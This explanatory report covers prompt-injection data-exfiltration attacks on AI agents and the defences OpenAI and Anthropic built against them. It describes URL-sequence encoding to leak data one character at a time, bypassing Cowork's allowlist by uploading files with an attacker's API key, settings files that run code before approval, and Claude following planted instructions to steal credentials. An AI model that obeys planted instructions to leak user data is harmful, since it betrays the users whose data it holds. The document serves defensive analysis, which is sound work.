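*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware got past a restriction OpenAI had introduced after ShadowLeak. The researchers supplied a ready-made URL for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked data one character at a time by opening these URLs in the right order. OpenAI then generally required links found in emails to appear in a well-known public index.

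In January 2026, OpenAI explained its broader use of an index of public web addresses. A crawler, a program that finds web pages by following links, records the addresses without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a page or loads an image, the software checks whether the exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent can load it automatically. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

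A list of trusted sites would be simpler than the index check, but it would allow too much. If the list includes a news site, the agent can open any address on that site, including one with a customer's bank balance added at the end. The site may also redirect the agent to an attacker's server, which a check of only the first domain would miss. The index check would reject the address containing the balance, because the crawler had no access to the balance and is very unlikely to have recorded that address.

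OpenAI also argues that a strict list of sites produces so many warnings that people click through them without thinking. The index covers far more of the web than a list of well-known sites could, so it should interrupt users less often. Users will still see warnings for harmless pages the crawler has not found, such as very new ones.

The check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data in the address itself. OpenAI does not promise that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions, so an agent that reads an approved page could still leak data through another channel. An attacker could also assign a letter or digit to each of a set of approved addresses and have the agent spell out data by requesting them in order, a weakness that OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a large blog probably already has 36 indexed addresses,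 enough for every letter and digit. With thousands of addresses, an attacker could assign one to each word. With 10,000 indexed pages, one for each four-digit password, an attacker could learn the password from a single request.

Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. A ban on repeats would limit the total leak. With 36 addresses that the agent can each open once at most, the number of possible sequences is

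36!/36! + 36!/35! + … + 36!/0! ≈ e × 36!,

which corresponds to about 140 bits, or 42 decimal digits, if the attacker can see the order of the requests. Without the order, the attacker learns only which addresses the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits. These limits rise quickly with the number of addresses, so the ban would do less against someone with thousands of indexed pages. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already used either measure.

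OpenAI said in March 2026 that the mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, also covered page visits in its Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. The Codex leak a month later showed that coverage was still uneven.

### Domain allowlists and Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can access only folders the user has selected. A proxy, software that relays network requests, lets this code contact only domains on an allowlist. The allowlist is coarser than a rule that permits individual addresses, because it permits every address on each listed domain.

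PromptArmor found a way around the list, and the workaround became public in January 2026. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May, explains the flaw. The list had to include the domain of Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also stores files for anyone with an account. In the attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy checked only the destination, so it allowed the upload.

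Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything its services can do. A destination is safe only if outsiders cannot read what the agent sends there. In this case, the access key determined who could read the files, but the proxy did not check the key. Outsiders could also read what was sent to the Google form that received Superhuman users' emails and to the request-testing service on Antigravity's default list.

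Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to the API only if it carries the temporary token Anthropic issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, since those fetches might have relayed data as Microsoft's servers did in EchoLeak. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

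Similar leaks had already been possible in Claude's chat application. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, from October 2025, describes how planted text made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file in its code execution environment, then upload the file through the same API. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that Oasis Security later used this route in ordinary Claude sessions with no added tools. A proxy in Cowork's virtual machine does not protect other products that permit the same domain.

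Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held in every incident it describes, while the parts Anthropic had written itself failed. But isolation also blocks companies' monitoring software from inspecting the virtual machine, so administrators can't use it to watch the agent live. They can retrieve event logs afterwards, but these may not help much, since a theft through a permitted service looks like a successful, authorised request.

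In October 2026 Anthropic extended the host limits that developers can set in Managed Agents to cover the agent's web search and web fetch tools. The limits had previously applied to the agent's code but not to these tools. Since 20 October, administrators have also been able to turn off web fetch for their whole organisation or restrict it to certain domains. For Managed Agents, both the organisation's list and the agent's own must allow every address, including any reached through a redirect. Checking redirects deals with OpenAI's objection about them, but administrators still have to know what outsiders can read on each permitted domain.

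Even a careful list applies regardless of what a request contains. As Kim and colleagues observe, opening a public address is usually acceptable unless the address includes confidential data, so a fixed list permits either too much or too little.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode turns off many of ChatGPT's outgoing channels instead of judging each request. OpenAI announced it for business, education and healthcare plans in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The mode is optional, and OpenAI originally intended it for people at high risk, such as executives and security teams.

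OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page as it stood in December 2026, gives the current rules:

| Function | Effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT may not retrieve or display them |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off |
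| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Memory, file uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Network access in the coding agent Codex | No change |

Browsing stored copies gives stronger protection than the index check. With the index check, the agent still contacts the live website, so the site's owner can see which of several approved addresses it opened. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, so the owner learns nothing from the choice of page. However, some search results are out of date or missing, and users lose the features that do the most work for them.

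The mode is meant only to stop data from leaving. Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will stop every leak, and it names apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

Apps are the largest exception for companies, because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them in managed workspaces. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling any untrusted app for people in the mode. It also advises against letting a trusted app write or change anything unless administrators can confirm that an attacker would not see the result. Cowork's allowlist failed this same test. OpenAI considers read-only access for a trusted app less risky, although the data could still leak through another channel.

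The exception for Codex could mislead people in the same way as Rovo's web search setting, because someone who turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT may assume that it covers OpenAI's other agents. Codex has its own network access settings, where developers can list permitted domains and choose which types of request to allow. OpenAI labels network access "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to allow it. Allowing only requests that read pages would not prevent leaks, because the requested address can itself contain confidential data.

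### Human approval

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked for the user's approval before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because most users were programmers who could judge the commands. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of the requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

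The 93% approval rate does not measure how often users miss an attack. Nearly all requests in ordinary work are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would also approve most of them. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, the overall rate would be about 93% whether users rejected all the malicious requests or none. To measure the protection, a test would have to insert harmful requests and count how many of them users reject. The rate does show that the great majority of interruptions changed nothing, which helps explain why people stop reading them. It also gives little support to the assumption of an ideal approver in the tests of PRUDENTIA and FLOWSH.

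Experienced users let actions run automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the task as a whole instead of checking each step. This can be a sensible way to catch a bad edit, since the user can still undo it, but it works poorly against data theft, which is irreversible.

Approval also fails if the software acts before the user can respond. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing an automatic command in a shared code project. When Claude Code started, it read the file and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has answered.

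In other cases the user supplies the harmful instructions. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's request had none to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access could have stopped this theft reliably.

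OpenAI's Safe Url confirmation request shows the user the information that opening the URL would send. Most people can judge whether they want to send their home address to a website, but judging a long shell command takes expertise. Cowork's users are often not programmers, so Anthropic relies on the virtual machine's fixed limits instead of asking them to assess commands.

### Published figures and vendors' descriptions

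Anthropic has tried to reduce approval requests in two ways. One is a sandbox for Claude Code that permits changes only within the project folder and blocks network access by default. It reduced permission requests by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevents. Anthropic has published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can inspect it.

The other is auto mode, in which a model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. According to published error rates, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. If an agent attempted three such actions and the misses were independent, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The 17% rate covers actions the agent takes on its own initiative, so the miss rate for commands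 prompted by an attacker could be quite different. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Outside tests of Claude Code's safeguards as a whole are less reassuring. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts after it was asked to summarise a web page. The article also reports that Anthropic said the behaviour was as designed.

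For the address rules, Cowork's allowlist and Lockdown Mode, the evidence is mainly the vendors' descriptions and the failures researchers have reported. Neither company's announcements give a leak rate with and without these controls. Such a rate would be less informative than for a classifier, because software that compares an address with a list gives the same answer every time. Outsiders can test the rule directly, as Willison did in 2025 when Claude's chat application would not open an address it had composed. But such a test covers only the channel tested, and the failures involving Paul's links and PromptArmor's upload occurred even though the rule worked exactly as written.

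Safe Url is harder to assess from a description, because it has to detect whether an address contains something from the conversation. OpenAI reports that it is rarely needed, because the model refuses most known attacks. OpenAI's announcements do not include figures for how many leaks Safe Url stops or misses, or how often users approve a transfer after seeing the warning.
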